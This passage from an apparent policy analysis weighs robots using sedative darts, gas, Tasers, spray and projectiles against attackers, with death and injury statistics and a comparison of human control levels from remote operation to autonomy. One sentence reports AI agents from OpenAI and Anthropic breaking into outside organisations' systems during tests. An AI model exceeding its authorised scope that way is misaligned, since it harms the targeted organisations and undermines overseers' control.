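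The idea of excited delirium spread anyway, and in 2009 a panel of the American College of Emergency Physicians declared the condition real and called for "aggressive chemical sedation". Several panel members had ties to Taser's manufacturer or worked as expert witnesses for police, which the panel's paper did not disclose. The panel's chairman told Foley and colleagues that the college didn't require disclosure then and that the company had no influence on the outcome. The college withdrew its approval of the paper in 2023, and no major medical association now accepts the diagnosis. The college still recognises "hyperactive delirium with severe agitation", which doctors can treat with sedation, so the dispute is partly over terminology and partly over the cause of the deaths.

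A developer training software on examples of people who "needed" sedation would find years of ambulance and police records that use the discredited label. Responders disproportionately attributed its symptoms to Black people, and software trained on those records would learn to do the same.

### Deaths after sedation and police restraint

Reporters led by the Associated Press found that at least 94 people died between 2012 and 2021 after medics sedated them and police restrained them. About half were Black. Foley and colleagues report that roughly half of the deaths followed midazolam and at least 19 involved ketamine, so switching drugs would not remove the danger.

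The reporters could not determine what part sedatives played in each of the 94 deaths. Many of the dead had taken drugs or alcohol, police had shocked half of them with a Taser, and officers had held most of them face down. Medical experts told the reporters that a sedative could have made no difference to someone who was already dying, could have been the last of several factors that together caused the death, or could have been the main cause. Official rulings named sedation as a cause or contributing factor in only about a dozen of the deaths. That is probably an undercount, because some autopsy reports did not mention that the person had been sedated.

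There is a good medical explanation for the danger of sedating someone while holding him down. A person who has been running and fighting builds up acid in his blood, and his body corrects this by breathing hard to get rid of carbon dioxide. A sedative dulls the urge to breathe hard. If someone is also pressing on his back, he can't breathe deeply even if he tries, and his heart can stop within minutes.

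A person struggling to breathe can look like he is fighting. In Richmond, California, in 2021, Ivan Gutzalenko bucked under two officers while he was having trouble breathing. A paramedic took this for aggression and went to fetch midazolam. Three minutes later he came back and injected Gutzalenko, who was by then lying still. Gutzalenko's heart stopped, which a pathologist attributed to the restraint and methamphetamine, not the midazolam. A violence classifier might well have made the same mistake as the paramedic and given the struggle a high score.

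The attacker on the station concourse would have been running and fighting when the dart hit him. If the dart slowed him down, passengers would probably pile onto him and hold him face down, the position most of the 94 were in. The robot could play a recorded instruction to roll him onto his side, but frightened people would probably not obey it.

#### The case for medical sedation

Supporters of sedation say that medics use it safely thousands of times a year, that it gets people in a drug or psychiatric crisis to hospital quickly, and that it protects the crews. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 a year, the 94 deaths over ten years amount to at most about one in 200 sedations, even if the drug caused them all. But 94 is a minimum, and many of the sedations presumably involved no police restraint, so the risk after a violent struggle could be higher.

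The use of ketamine outside hospitals began with a success in Minneapolis in 2004, when a disturbed man had cut himself with a bottle and was pacing on the edge of a highway bridge. Officers grabbed him through a fence, and John Hick, a doctor who had heard the call on his radio, drove there and injected him with ketamine. The man stopped struggling and responders lowered him to safety. Sedation worked well here, but officers were already holding the man, and Hick stayed and kept him breathing with a mask. A robot firing a dart into a crowd would have almost none of these advantages.

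Peter Canning, a Connecticut paramedic who supports sedating truly violent patients, told reporters that sedated patients stop fighting and are asleep by the time they reach hospital. That is a reasonable goal for an ambulance crew, and it suggests a possible role for sedatives after an attack, when officers have control of the attacker and a medic can examine and monitor him.

### The Moscow theatre siege

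A sedative gas would avoid the delay while an injected drug passes from the muscle into the blood. The most important case is the siege of the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow, where more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage on 23 October 2002. They had placed explosives in the building, and 18 suicide bombers sat among the hostages. Early on 26 October, Russian security forces released a narcotic gas into the auditorium. They stormed it a few minutes later, once most attackers had lost consciousness, and shot most of the suicide bombers as the bombers lay unconscious.

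More than 730 hostages survived. By the end of 2002, investigators had counted 129 dead, three of whom had been shot, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). Fidler puts the death rate at 16%, using a lower estimate of about 830 hostages. Russia never disclosed the gas's exact formula, but outside experts believe it was a relative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid.

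The Russian government said that it had based the amount of gas on "an average person's reaction". With one amount used for the whole crowd, some hostages stayed awake and walked out by themselves, while others in the same hall died. The court found that the gas had "no immediate effect", since some of the attackers remained conscious for a time. The security forces had three days to prepare and used the gas in a closed building, but it still did not sedate people instantly or safely.

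Unlike a dart, gas reaches victims and bystanders as well as the attacker. How much each person takes in depends on where they are, how hard they are breathing and how long they stay. Afterwards, everybody in the area may need medical help at once. Former hostages and relatives told the court that rescuers had laid unconscious people on their backs, where some choked on their vomit or tongues, and that hospital staff hadn't been told what the gas was. The government disputed this and said rescuers had given an antidote and completed the evacuation in an hour and a quarter.

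The court accepted the use of the gas, because the explosives could have killed everyone and the gas left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue was done well. But it ruled that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue so badly. The faults included poor coordination, delayed evacuation and a lack of medical equipment, according to the Russian news agency TASS. The court ordered Russia to pay about 1.25 million euros, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

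Both sides of the debate about less-lethal weapons cite the Moscow theater siege. Advocates say that the gas and the assault together saved most of the hostages, and that an assault alone would not have. That is plausible for a hall full of explosives, but a stabbing at a station poses no comparable threat that could justify deaths from the gas. Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist, argues in *"Nonlethal" Chemical Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that even on optimistic assumptions such drugs would kill 10 to 20% of the people exposed. He puts the figure for civilian handguns at about 10%. If he is right, a gas of this kind doesn't qualify as a less-lethal weapon. He also thinks the tactic would work only once, because the next hostage-takers would bring gas masks.

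### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states. It defines a *toxic chemical* as one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm", and a sedative that knocks a person out clearly fits. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and its "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. Most experts thought Russia's use of gas in Moscow fell under the law enforcement exemption.

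The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use pepper spray and tear gas, which it classes as *riot control agents*. These chemicals irritate the senses or briefly disable people, and their effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty also lets police use sedatives. *Incapacitating Chemical Agents* (ICRC, 2013), which reports on an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross, presents both views. It also reports that there is no scientific dividing line between an "incapacitating" chemical and a lethal one.

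Fidler argues that the exemption covers more than riot control agents, because its wording refers to toxic chemicals in general and states may use lethal drugs for executions. But he reads "types and quantities" as a strict limit. When police can control neither the dose nor the conditions of exposure, they may use a drug only in an extreme emergency, after less dangerous means have failed. Otherwise they must have the person in physical custody, and even then human rights law rules out nearly all uses other than medical treatment.

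#### The 2021 decision and Russia's objections

In December 2021 the treaty's member states adopted a decision, sponsored by 52 of them, on drugs that act on the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). The treaty permits some uses of chemicals for law enforcement, but the decision says these do not include spreading such drugs as an *aerosol*, a mist or fine powder that people breathe in. According to OPCW (2021), the organisation that oversees the treaty, its scientific advisers had found that drugs which are safe under medical control can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The decision therefore rules out using a robot to spray a sedative at an attacker.

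Russia had objected to an earlier draft in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (Russian Federation, 2021). Russia said the draft neither defined nor listed the drugs it covered, so any state could accuse another of a violation. It also said that the decision would create new obligations without a formal amendment to the treaty, and that each state has the right to decide how to enforce its laws. The complaint about definitions is partly justified, since police and drug makers would find a list easier to follow, but a list would also encourage chemists to make drugs that aren't on it.

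Russia also argued that there is no alternative to inhalation when police must stop someone rapidly and reversibly, as in a terrorist attack. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so after the Moscow theatre siege, and the deaths there make "reversibly" hard to accept. But the trials of injected drugs give some support to its claim about speed. If Russia is right, the decision rules out the only route fast enough for a robot to stop an attack.

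The decision does not cover injection, so the legality of a sedative dart still depends on the older dispute about the exemption. Under Fidler's reading, police might be able to justify a robot's use of a dart against a man who is stabbing people and whom nothing milder has stopped. They could hardly justify using one against two men in a fist fight, and a city that used darts routinely would be in a much weaker legal position than one that kept them for emergencies.

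A shopping centre or private guard company would have a further problem, because the treaty's members must apply its prohibitions to people and companies on their territory, and it is doubtful that a private guard's robot is engaged in "law enforcement". Every member state has to designate a national authority for the treaty, and a buyer could ask it for a written opinion before signing a contract.

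## Other ways a robot could stop an attacker

Electroshock weapons, pepper spray and foam rounds take effect almost as soon as they hit, without the long delay of a sedative dart. In the time budget, a weapon that worked at once would let the fast drone end an attack after about 20 seconds and the slow ground robot after about 134. The average school attack in 2024 lasted well beyond both times, at 198 seconds. But these weapons often fail, and even when they work, the effect may not last until officers arrive.

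The injury rates in the table come from *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025), a review of 19 studies of real police incidents, most of them American. The first rate is the average for all the studies, and the second is for the better studies only. The failure rates are for Los Angeles and come from LAPD's *2022 Use of Force Year-End Review* and the Los Angeles Times (2024).

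| Means | Effect on the body | Time to effect | Failures in the field | People injured | Main risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroshock weapon | Muscles contract and the person falls | Immediate | 49% of activations | 25% / 27% | A probe hits the wrong person |
| Pepper spray | Burning pain, swollen eyes, laboured breathing | Immediate | No comparable figure | 20% / 6% | Spray drifts through the crowd |
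| Impact projectile | Pain from a hard blow | Immediate | 63% of foam rounds | No average; some deaths | A stray round hits someone's eye or chest |
| Net | Tangles arms and legs | About a second | No field figures | No field figures | The net catches several people |
| Smoke | Blocks sight | Seconds | No field figures | No field figures | People can't find the exit |
| Light and sound | Distract or startle | Immediate | No field figures | No field figures | Panic |
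| Physical blocking | Gets in the way or knocks the person down | Immediate on contact | No field figures | No field figures | Collisions and blocked exits |

The injury rates are imprecise because studies define injury differently. Reported rates for electroshock weapons range from 0 to 76%. Three of the four studies that compared these weapons with all other force used by police found that the weapons cut the risk of injury by 65 to 87%. But two of those three didn't count puncture wounds from the probes as injuries, and the fourth study found a risk almost 14 times higher.

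Most injuries are minor. In San José, California, 77% of police uses of force in 2025 injured the person, but about a third of the injured only complained of pain, according to *UOF Summary Report #10* (Scales, 2026). If a robot fired an electroshock weapon at the 20 innocent people in the earlier example with a human alarm, it would injure about five of them. That is much less dangerous than sedating all 20, but it would still be hard to justify to the people injured.

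### Electroshock weapons

An electroshock weapon such as the Taser fires probes that trail thin wires. If the probes attach properly, pulses of current make the person's muscles contract, so he can't control his body. Pressing the weapon against someone causes pain but doesn't disable his muscles.

Los Angeles police rated 219 of 432 electroshock weapon activations in 2022 (51%) as effective. A robot could fire a second time, but a thick coat that stopped the first probes might stop the next ones too. The weapon may work somewhat better when it is tried first. In San José, more than half of the incidents involving electroshock weapons went on to five or six exchanges of force and resistance. Scales attributes this to officers often using the weapon only after failing to control the person with their hands.

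The standard shock lasts five seconds. After that the person can get up, so an officer has to handcuff him quickly or shock him again. In England and Wales, 22% of discharges in the year to March 2025 involved more than one firing, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). A robot that can't handcuff anyone would have to keep shocking the attacker until police arrived. If they took two minutes, it would need 24 shocks in a row to keep him down.

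Nobody knows whether that would be safe. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* reviewed 33 experiments and rated the risk as low, especially for shocks of up to 5 to 15 seconds, but 22 had a higher risk of bias. Nielsen and colleagues add that such research mostly used healthy volunteers and that manufacturers funded several of the studies. *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022) calls the Taser relatively safe if police use it lawfully, although it has been implicated in a small number of deaths. A person who is shocked can also fall and injure their head, and on a railway platform they could fall onto the tracks.

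Officers usually don't need to fire an electroshock weapon when they use one. British forces submitted 33,421 reports of its use in that year, and only 8% of those that stated the type of use involved a discharge. In the rest, officers drew the weapon, aimed it, put its red dot on the person or made it spark. A robot could also aim first, so many false alarms would be frightening but physically harmless. But a man who is already stabbing people may not notice a red dot on his chest, so a robot sent to serious attacks would probably have to fire in far more than 8% of cases.

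### Pepper spray and impact projectiles

Pepper spray has the lowest injury rate in the table. In four comparisons with all other types of force or with electroshock weapons, it reduced the risk of injury by 69 to 92%. It was also among the fastest options in San José, where about a quarter of incidents involving spray ended within one or two exchanges.

A robot could use irritant spray from closer than an officer would dare, which should make it easier to hit the attacker's face. But spray doesn't disarm anyone, and a man with a knife may keep swinging it when he can't see. On a packed concourse, the spray would also reach people trying to get away, including some with asthma. A robot would hold back to protect them, as an officer might, only if its designers had programmed it to.

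Impact projectiles do worse at stopping people. The launcher used by Los Angeles police fires hard foam at more than 200 miles an hour, and about 37% of the rounds officers fired in 2023 subdued the target. The department had reported roughly 45% for the previous three years, using a different counting method. Five of the incidents in which officers used both the launcher and their guns ended in a death.

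How badly a round injures someone depends heavily on where it hits. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets* (2026) cites a collection of 373 injuries, of which 19.1% were to the chest, and a 2008 incident in China in which rubber projectiles killed two people by hitting them in the chest. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* finds no range of energies known to be safe for the eyes. It also quotes the UN Human Rights Office, which considers rounds that scatter several projectiles inaccurate and indiscriminate, so a robot should not use them in a crowd.

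A target can move while a round is in the air, so even a robot that aims more steadily than a frightened officer can miss. At 200 miles an hour, a round takes about 0.45 seconds to cross the 40 metres from the ticket barriers. A man moving sideways at two metres per second travels 90 centimetres in that time, enough for the round to hit the person beside him. From ten metres away, he would move only about 22 centimetres, but the round could still hit an arm instead of the belly, or miss.

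Police records may not show how many people such rounds injure. Rynning (2025) reported that Los Angeles police fired 2,431 less-lethal rounds during nine days of protests in June 2025 and recorded 12 injuries from the rounds and tear gas combined. Yet the paper on chest impacts cites reports of dozens of chest injuries from police projectiles in that year's unrest, although forces other than the Los Angeles police may have caused some of them. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) reports that a single Los Angeles trauma centre treated 14 people for projectile injuries within 48 hours in 2020. A buyer should therefore ask for hospital data as well.

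### Nets, smoke, sirens and blocking

A net could hold someone for longer than five seconds without a drug or an electric current. If the robot netted the wrong person, that person would probably suffer only a fright and a fall. But a net needs space to open, and an attacker with a knife might cut himself free. If a bystander were wrestling with him, the net could trap them both with the knife. There seem to be no published police figures on how often nets work, and a maker's demonstration on a lone, unarmed volunteer would be weak evidence.

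Smoke greatly reduced the number of victims in the virtual-reality experiment, while lights and a siren alone had little effect. Lights and sirens can warn people to leave, but a robot should not rely on them to stop a determined attacker.

A robot could block an attacker by driving between him and his next victim. This needs no weapon, but it could also close off the victim's only exit. A drone could ram the attacker, but the impact could break bones in his face, or in a bystander's face if the attacker ducked. A one-kilogram drone flying at 50 to 60 miles an hour has 250 to 360 joules of kinetic energy, two to three times that of a baseball pitched at 90 miles an hour.

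Taking the weapon away would be better than any of these. The Sacramento drone did this with a magnet, but the man was hiding in the corner of a garage, and readers of Schneier's *Robot Police Officers* (2026) pointed out that his hand hardly moved in the video. A magnet is unlikely to work against someone who holds on to the weapon.

### Deaths after police force

All of these methods can contribute to a death. The Associated Press investigation that counted deaths after sedation also identified 1,036 people who died between 2012 and 2021 after American police used force that isn't meant to kill. Medical officials cited the police as causing or contributing to about half of the deaths (Dunklin, 2024, *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force*). In about 30% of the cases, police were dealing with someone who was injuring others or posed a danger. About 25% of the dead had threatened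 nobody or had committed minor infractions at most.

Nobody knows how often police used such force, so the total can't be converted into a death rate. If they used it 100,000 times a year, about one use in 1,000 was followed by a death, or about one in 10,000 if they used it a million times a year. The total also includes many kinds of force, often several in one case, so it can't show whether a Taser is more dangerous than pepper spray.

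Scales gives an average of 3.7 uses of force per 100 arrests for about 100 police agencies. If that rate held nationwide and police made ten million arrests a year, there was roughly one death for every 3,600 uses of force. The true risk could be higher, since Frontline, which took part in the investigation, says the count of deaths is too low. It could also be lower, because some of the people would have died anyway, for example from an overdose.

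### Restraint and medical care

In 740 of the 1,036 cases, officers held the person face down, according to the University of Maryland, another partner in the investigation. The minutes after the robot fires are therefore at least as important as the shot. Somebody has to move the knife out of reach, restrain the attacker, roll him onto his side, check that he is breathing and give first aid if he isn't. A robot can call an ambulance and perhaps warn people that he has stopped moving, but today's patrol robots can't do the rest.

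*Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden* (Tyr, Lindeman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on why restraint kills. It reports 52 sudden deaths during restraint between 1992 and 2024. Of the people who died, 90% had been face down and 69% had taken stimulants. Police had used pepper spray in 12 cases and electroshock weapons in none. This doesn't show that electroshock weapons are safe, because Swedish police only introduced them in 2022.

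Tyr and colleagues blame the same build-up of acid that makes sedation during restraint dangerous. After the struggle, the person may have to breathe 80 to 100 litres of air a minute, compared with 4 to 6 at rest. Restraint prevents them from breathing this much and reduces the blood returning to the heart. Blood samples from 15 of the people fit this explanation. Their average pH was 6.52, far more acidic than the normal 7.35 to 7.45 and more acidic than in most other cardiac arrests.

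The study can't show how often restraint leads to death, because it includes only people who died. It also suggests that the priming phase occurs almost exclusively in people with severe delirium, so a calculating attacker may face less danger than a confused one. But a robot could hardly tell the two apart, and resuscitation may come too late, since rescuers attempted it in 47 of the 52 fatal cases.

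Training might help. Swedish police began teaching recruits about the danger in 1997, and deaths fell from an average of 2.5 a year in the 1990s to about one a year over the next two decades. The average has since risen to 2.4 a year. With so few deaths, training may have had nothing to do with the fall. The passengers who would pile onto an attacker before officers arrived also wouldn't have had this training.

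Even police officers can fail to notice that a person they are restraining is in danger. Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens describe a man who went still under restraint, and two minutes passed before the officer realised that he didn't seem to be breathing. Giving the robot a binding device wouldn't necessarily help either. Bloomberg Government's *‘I Can’t Breathe.’ Police Use Restraint With Fatal Results* describes deaths involving the Wrap, a restraint device that, according to its manual, police should apply with the person face down.

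LAPD's *2024 Use of Force Year-End Review* says officers must request an ambulance for anyone injured by force and promptly give first aid. A city could apply the same rule to robots by allowing them to fire only where trained staff can reach anyone they hit within, say, a minute. The robots would then be more useful in a staffed station than in an empty car park at night.

### Whether less-lethal weapons replace guns

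The usual argument for less-lethal weapons is that they replace bullets. But police may also use them on people they would otherwise have talked down, which increases the use of force. Studies of police forces that introduced electroshock weapons give some support to both views.

In the before-and-after comparisons that Nielsen and colleagues collected, the risk of injury to the person fell by 30 to 68% after agencies adopted shock weapons. The risk was also 44 to 78% lower at agencies with the weapons than at agencies without them. This is good evidence that a shock often replaces something rougher, such as a baton or a fight on the ground. But one study found that sudden deaths in custody became 6.4 times as frequent after agencies introduced the weapons. Such deaths are rare, so even a large relative increase may mean few additional deaths.

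A weapon can also lower the injury rate while increasing the number of people hurt, if police use force more often once they have it. Suppose a police department uses force on 100 people a year and injures 40 of them. After buying electroshock weapons, it uses force on 200 people a year and injures 50. The injury rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, but ten more people are hurt each year. A council needs the total number of injuries as well as the rate to judge whether a weapon makes the public safer.

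Most shocks by British police must have replaced hands, batons, spray or talking rather than gunfire. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales filed 2,557 reports of discharging electroshock weapons and four of firing guns. If every shock had replaced a shooting, officers without the weapons would have fired guns about 640 times as often, yet most British officers don't carry a gun. Some shocks probably prevented serious harm, since the person's possession of a weapon was a factor in 65% of the reports involving less-lethal weapons.

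In Los Angeles, where officers do carry guns, there is also no clear sign that less-lethal weapons are replacing shootings. Wave Publication's *LAPD nearly matches last year’s police shootings just halfway through 2025* (2025) reports that a mid-2025 police review found a rise in the use of weapons such as beanbag rounds and stun guns, which the police chief took as a sign that officers were trying to de-escalate. But police shootings rose from 29 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, according to Crosstown's *Murders and robberies tumble in Los Angeles, while police shootings spike* (2026). These totals don't show whether there would have been even more shootings without the other weapons, because officers may have faced more dangerous situations.

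A city could truthfully say that a less-lethal weapon saves lives even if most of the people it was used on didn't need to be hurt. Suppose that being shot at by police carries a 30% risk of death, and that the weapon carries the risk of roughly one in 3,600 estimated above. The weapon then saves lives overall if it replaces gunfire in more than about one use in 1,000. But if officers would otherwise have talked to the other 999 people, the weapon would also injure about 250 of them, at the average rate for electroshock weapons.

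A robot could make this worse because its operator could use force without risking injury. In San José, 24% of police uses of force in 2025 injured an officer, which gives officers a reason to try talking first. Police probably also use weapons more when more are available. Recorded use of electroshock weapons in England and Wales doubled between 2018 and 2021, as police forces trained more officers and bought more devices, although better record-keeping explains part of the rise. Robots at every ticket barrier would make a weapon available there at all hours.

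Keeping the operator out of danger could also reduce force, because the operator can wait longer before firing. Whether robots increase or reduce force overall will depend largely on the rules. If a city lets the robot fire only when an officer would be justified in shooting, nearly every use will replace a police shooting or stop an attack that nobody else could have stopped in time. If the city also lets it fire at people who refuse to leave a station, most uses will probably add force that otherwise wouldn't have been used.

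## How much a human should control

Rules on when a robot may use force work only if a person or program applies them in the seconds before it fires. Of the four levels of control, only remote control and human confirmation require a person to act before the robot fires. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats approving and vetoing as different in kind, because the person who approves is a necessary part of the process, while someone with a veto stands outside it and can only correct it.

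### Remote control

A panic button or an AI camera that detects a weapon can raise the alarm for the school drones, but a pilot in Austin makes every decision to use force, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026). A toy gun could therefore bring the drones out, but the pilot would have a chance to notice that it was a toy before spraying anyone. Checking needn't add much delay, because the company's staff can investigate an alert while they launch the drones, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026).

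A remote operator may take longer to understand a scene through a camera than a drone takes to fly there. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* collects timings from research on driving. People grasp the gist of a picture within milliseconds, but when they watched videos of a three-lane road, they needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the cars' positions and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. Drivers took about 8 seconds to notice a developing hazard and, in simulators, about 12 to feel safe taking control.

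A trained team may do better than that, but a panicking crowd is harder to follow than three lanes of traffic. The pilot would probably see at once that people were fighting, but need several more seconds to work out who was attacking whom.

Remote control also adds errors. The video may be poor behind concrete walls, and the 3D map may not show a recent renovation. Some pilots are as young as 18, and DroneXL notes that no federal certification covers this indoor work, so schools depend on the company's training standards. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union shares the concern that operators who face no risk will overuse force. In 2022, Axon dropped a plan for Taser drones in schools after nine of its twelve ethics board members resigned over it.

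### Human confirmation

Under human confirmation, the operator sees the robot's proposal, perhaps a box labeled "attacker" around a man, and approves or refuses it. This saves time steering and aiming, and it lets the operator notice when the software has mistaken an umbrella for a rifle. The main new error is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 people played a drone-strike simulation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer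 at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1% before the advice and fell to 53.8% in those rounds, which is close to chance.

Another experiment found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public followed the AI's advice to switch to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time.

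Those shares are too low for judging a robot's operator, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. Training may explain the gap. But the public took part in 2022, in the original experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), and the cadets in 2025, so some of the gap could come from people having become more used to AI.

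Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, though the true rate may be much lower. An operator who rejected correct advice that often would leave many real attackers free to continue. The comparison covers 1,592 rounds for the public, which is roughly the number of all their easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, or 1,560). If it does include all of those rounds, the 45% counts many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

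The two experiments' results probably differ so much because participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, while those in the drone game could no longer see the marked picture. A robot's operator should therefore get evidence, such as a replay of the first blow, as well as a label.

Without better evidence, the operator may repeat the software's mistake. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that when ZeroEyes' analysts failed to stop the false alert about a clarinet in Florida, police heard that cameras had detected a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "pointed down the hallway". Dispatchers updated the officers after a further review of the footage, according to WKMG (2025). A second review can end a lockdown, but it would come too late for someone a robot had already shocked or injected.

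*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when people have too many decisions to make. A station operator may also develop the opposite habit and, after refusing 364 false alarms in a row, refuse the real attack. Managers could mix recordings of staged attacks and harmless scuffles into the alerts, with the robot disconnected, to measure how often operators make each mistake.

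### Human veto

A veto is meant to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement. The operator sees the same proposal, but with a countdown whose length the designer sets. The operator can stop any mistake they recognise in time, but if they can't decide before the countdown ends, the robot fires.

Attacks are so rare that the operator will usually have waited hours or weeks for one. *Underload on the Road* reports that when people watch for rare events, most of the decline in their performance comes in the first 15 minutes. In a study cited by *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, people detected 15% fewer targets after half an hour of a monotonous task. People also respond more slowly when targets are rare, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. A loud alarm would help an operator notice the proposal, but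 he would still have to work out what was happening. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes this as a known problem for people who supervise automation instead of doing the task themselves.

The best evidence on how long a person takes to take over from a machine comes from self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. In one large collection of cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the car's request to their first deliberate steering or braking, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than average. Researchers often allow 7 seconds, which may be too little for most drivers on real roads. Recommended allowances range from 5 to 15 seconds.

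The average driver would not have touched the controls before a two-second veto window closed. Some cars have allowed even less time. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane, so the drivers were formally in charge but had almost no chance to act.

Pressing a cancel button is easier than steering a car, so a robot's operator might manage it within two seconds. Knowing whether to press it is harder, because in that time he would get only the gist of the scene, such as two men struggling over a knife. The gist is the same whether the robot is aiming at the attacker or at the bystander who disarmed him.

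A longer window would give the operator time to catch the worst mistakes, but a veto would then be no faster than confirmation. If the robot always waited 12 seconds, it would wait even when the attack was obvious, whereas an operator with an "approve" button could press it as soon as they were sure. A veto still makes sense for actions that do little damage when they are wrong.

### The case for autonomy

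Supporters of autonomy can point out that even a good operator takes time to react. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, so people cannot monitor them in real time. This speed helps when the robot has correctly identified the attacker, but it also leaves no time for anyone to intervene if the robot targets the wrong person.

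Radio links fail too. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) suggests that autonomy may suit situations in which regular contact with an operator is impossible, which could include an underground station with a poor signal. But if the link is down 1% of the time and the station has one serious attack every ten years, a robot that needs approval would be unable to act in one attack per thousand years. A backup link would be a better remedy than switching to autonomy whenever the link failed. A robot that switched could act in that one attack, but it would still face 365 false alarms for each real one, or 20 if it waited for a person to raise the alarm.

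A city could require human confirmation without paying for an operator for every robot, because one operator could handle alerts from many. At one false alarm per million visits, 100 stations like the one in the earlier example would produce about ten alerts a day. If each took a minute, a single operator would be busy for only ten minutes of it. At ten times that rate, he would be busy about 7% of the time, so a second operator should be on duty, but the cost of both would be spread over 100 stations. If there were so many alerts that autonomy became cheaper than confirmation, it would be because the software was making many mistakes.

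Opponents say each of those mistakes leads to force against someone when the robot is autonomous, and a bad software update could make every robot worse at once. Outsiders can also mislead a robot or take it over at any level of human control, so staff on site should be able to switch it off. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents show that software can exceed its authorised scope, but they don't show how often a patrol robot with a short list of permitted actions would do so.

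### One attack under each level of control

Suppose a man stabs someone on the concourse and software raises the alarm five seconds later. The operator takes three seconds to turn to the screen and 12 to understand the scene, in line with the driving research. Approving a proposal takes one more second, and aiming and firing by remote control takes three. The operator studies the scene while the robot is on its way, and the veto window is two seconds. The weapon, unlike a sedative, works at once. The table gives the seconds from the first blow until the robot fires.

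| Level of control | Robot already beside the attack | Drone 10 seconds away | Ground robot 24 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | 23 | 23 | 32 |
| Human confirmation | 21 | 21 | 30 |
| Human veto | 7 | 17 | 31 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 15 | 29 |

Confirmation takes 16 seconds longer than autonomy if the robot is already beside the attack, 6 seconds longer with the drone and 1 second longer with the ground robot. With the ground robot, confirmation is a second faster than the veto, because the operator has decided by the time the robot arrives. If the attacker stabs one person a minute, the six-second delay with the drone adds about 0.1 victims. If he hits someone every 8.5 seconds, as the virtual-reality shooter did, it adds about 0.7.

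Autonomy is justified only if it prevents enough harm to make up for the innocent people the robot hits. With 20 false alarms per real attack, an autonomous robot would fire at 20 innocent people for each real attacker. If an operator had to approve each shot and wrongly approved 18% of the false alarms, as members of the public did in the aircraft experiment, the robot would fire at about four. Even at the 58% rate from the drone game, it would fire at about 12.

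Operators will also refuse to authorize force in some real attacks. If one wrongful use of force causes one unit of harm, stopping an attacker prevents nine, as in the earlier calculation. If operators refuse in one of every ten real attacks, and the delay lets a tenth of the preventable harm happen in the rest, requiring confirmation adds about 1.7 units of harm per real attack. It prevents 0.82 units per false alarm, so autonomy results in less harm only if there are fewer than about two false alarms for each real attack. Even if operators refused in 45% of real attacks, the limit would be between five and six false alarms per real attack, still far below 20.

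The case for autonomy is strongest when a gunman is shooting in a school corridor during a lockdown and a drone is a few metres from him. Few innocent people would be in view, and waiting 16 seconds could mean two more victims. Even then, the robot would need to tell the gunman from an armed guard or the first police officer to arrive.

### Mixed arrangements

A human can control some of the robot's actions more closely than others. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes such an arrangement for self-steering ships. When the system meets something unusual, it alerts a human and proposes one cautious manoeuvre to keep the ship safe and give the human more time to decide. The human can override the manoeuvre immediately.

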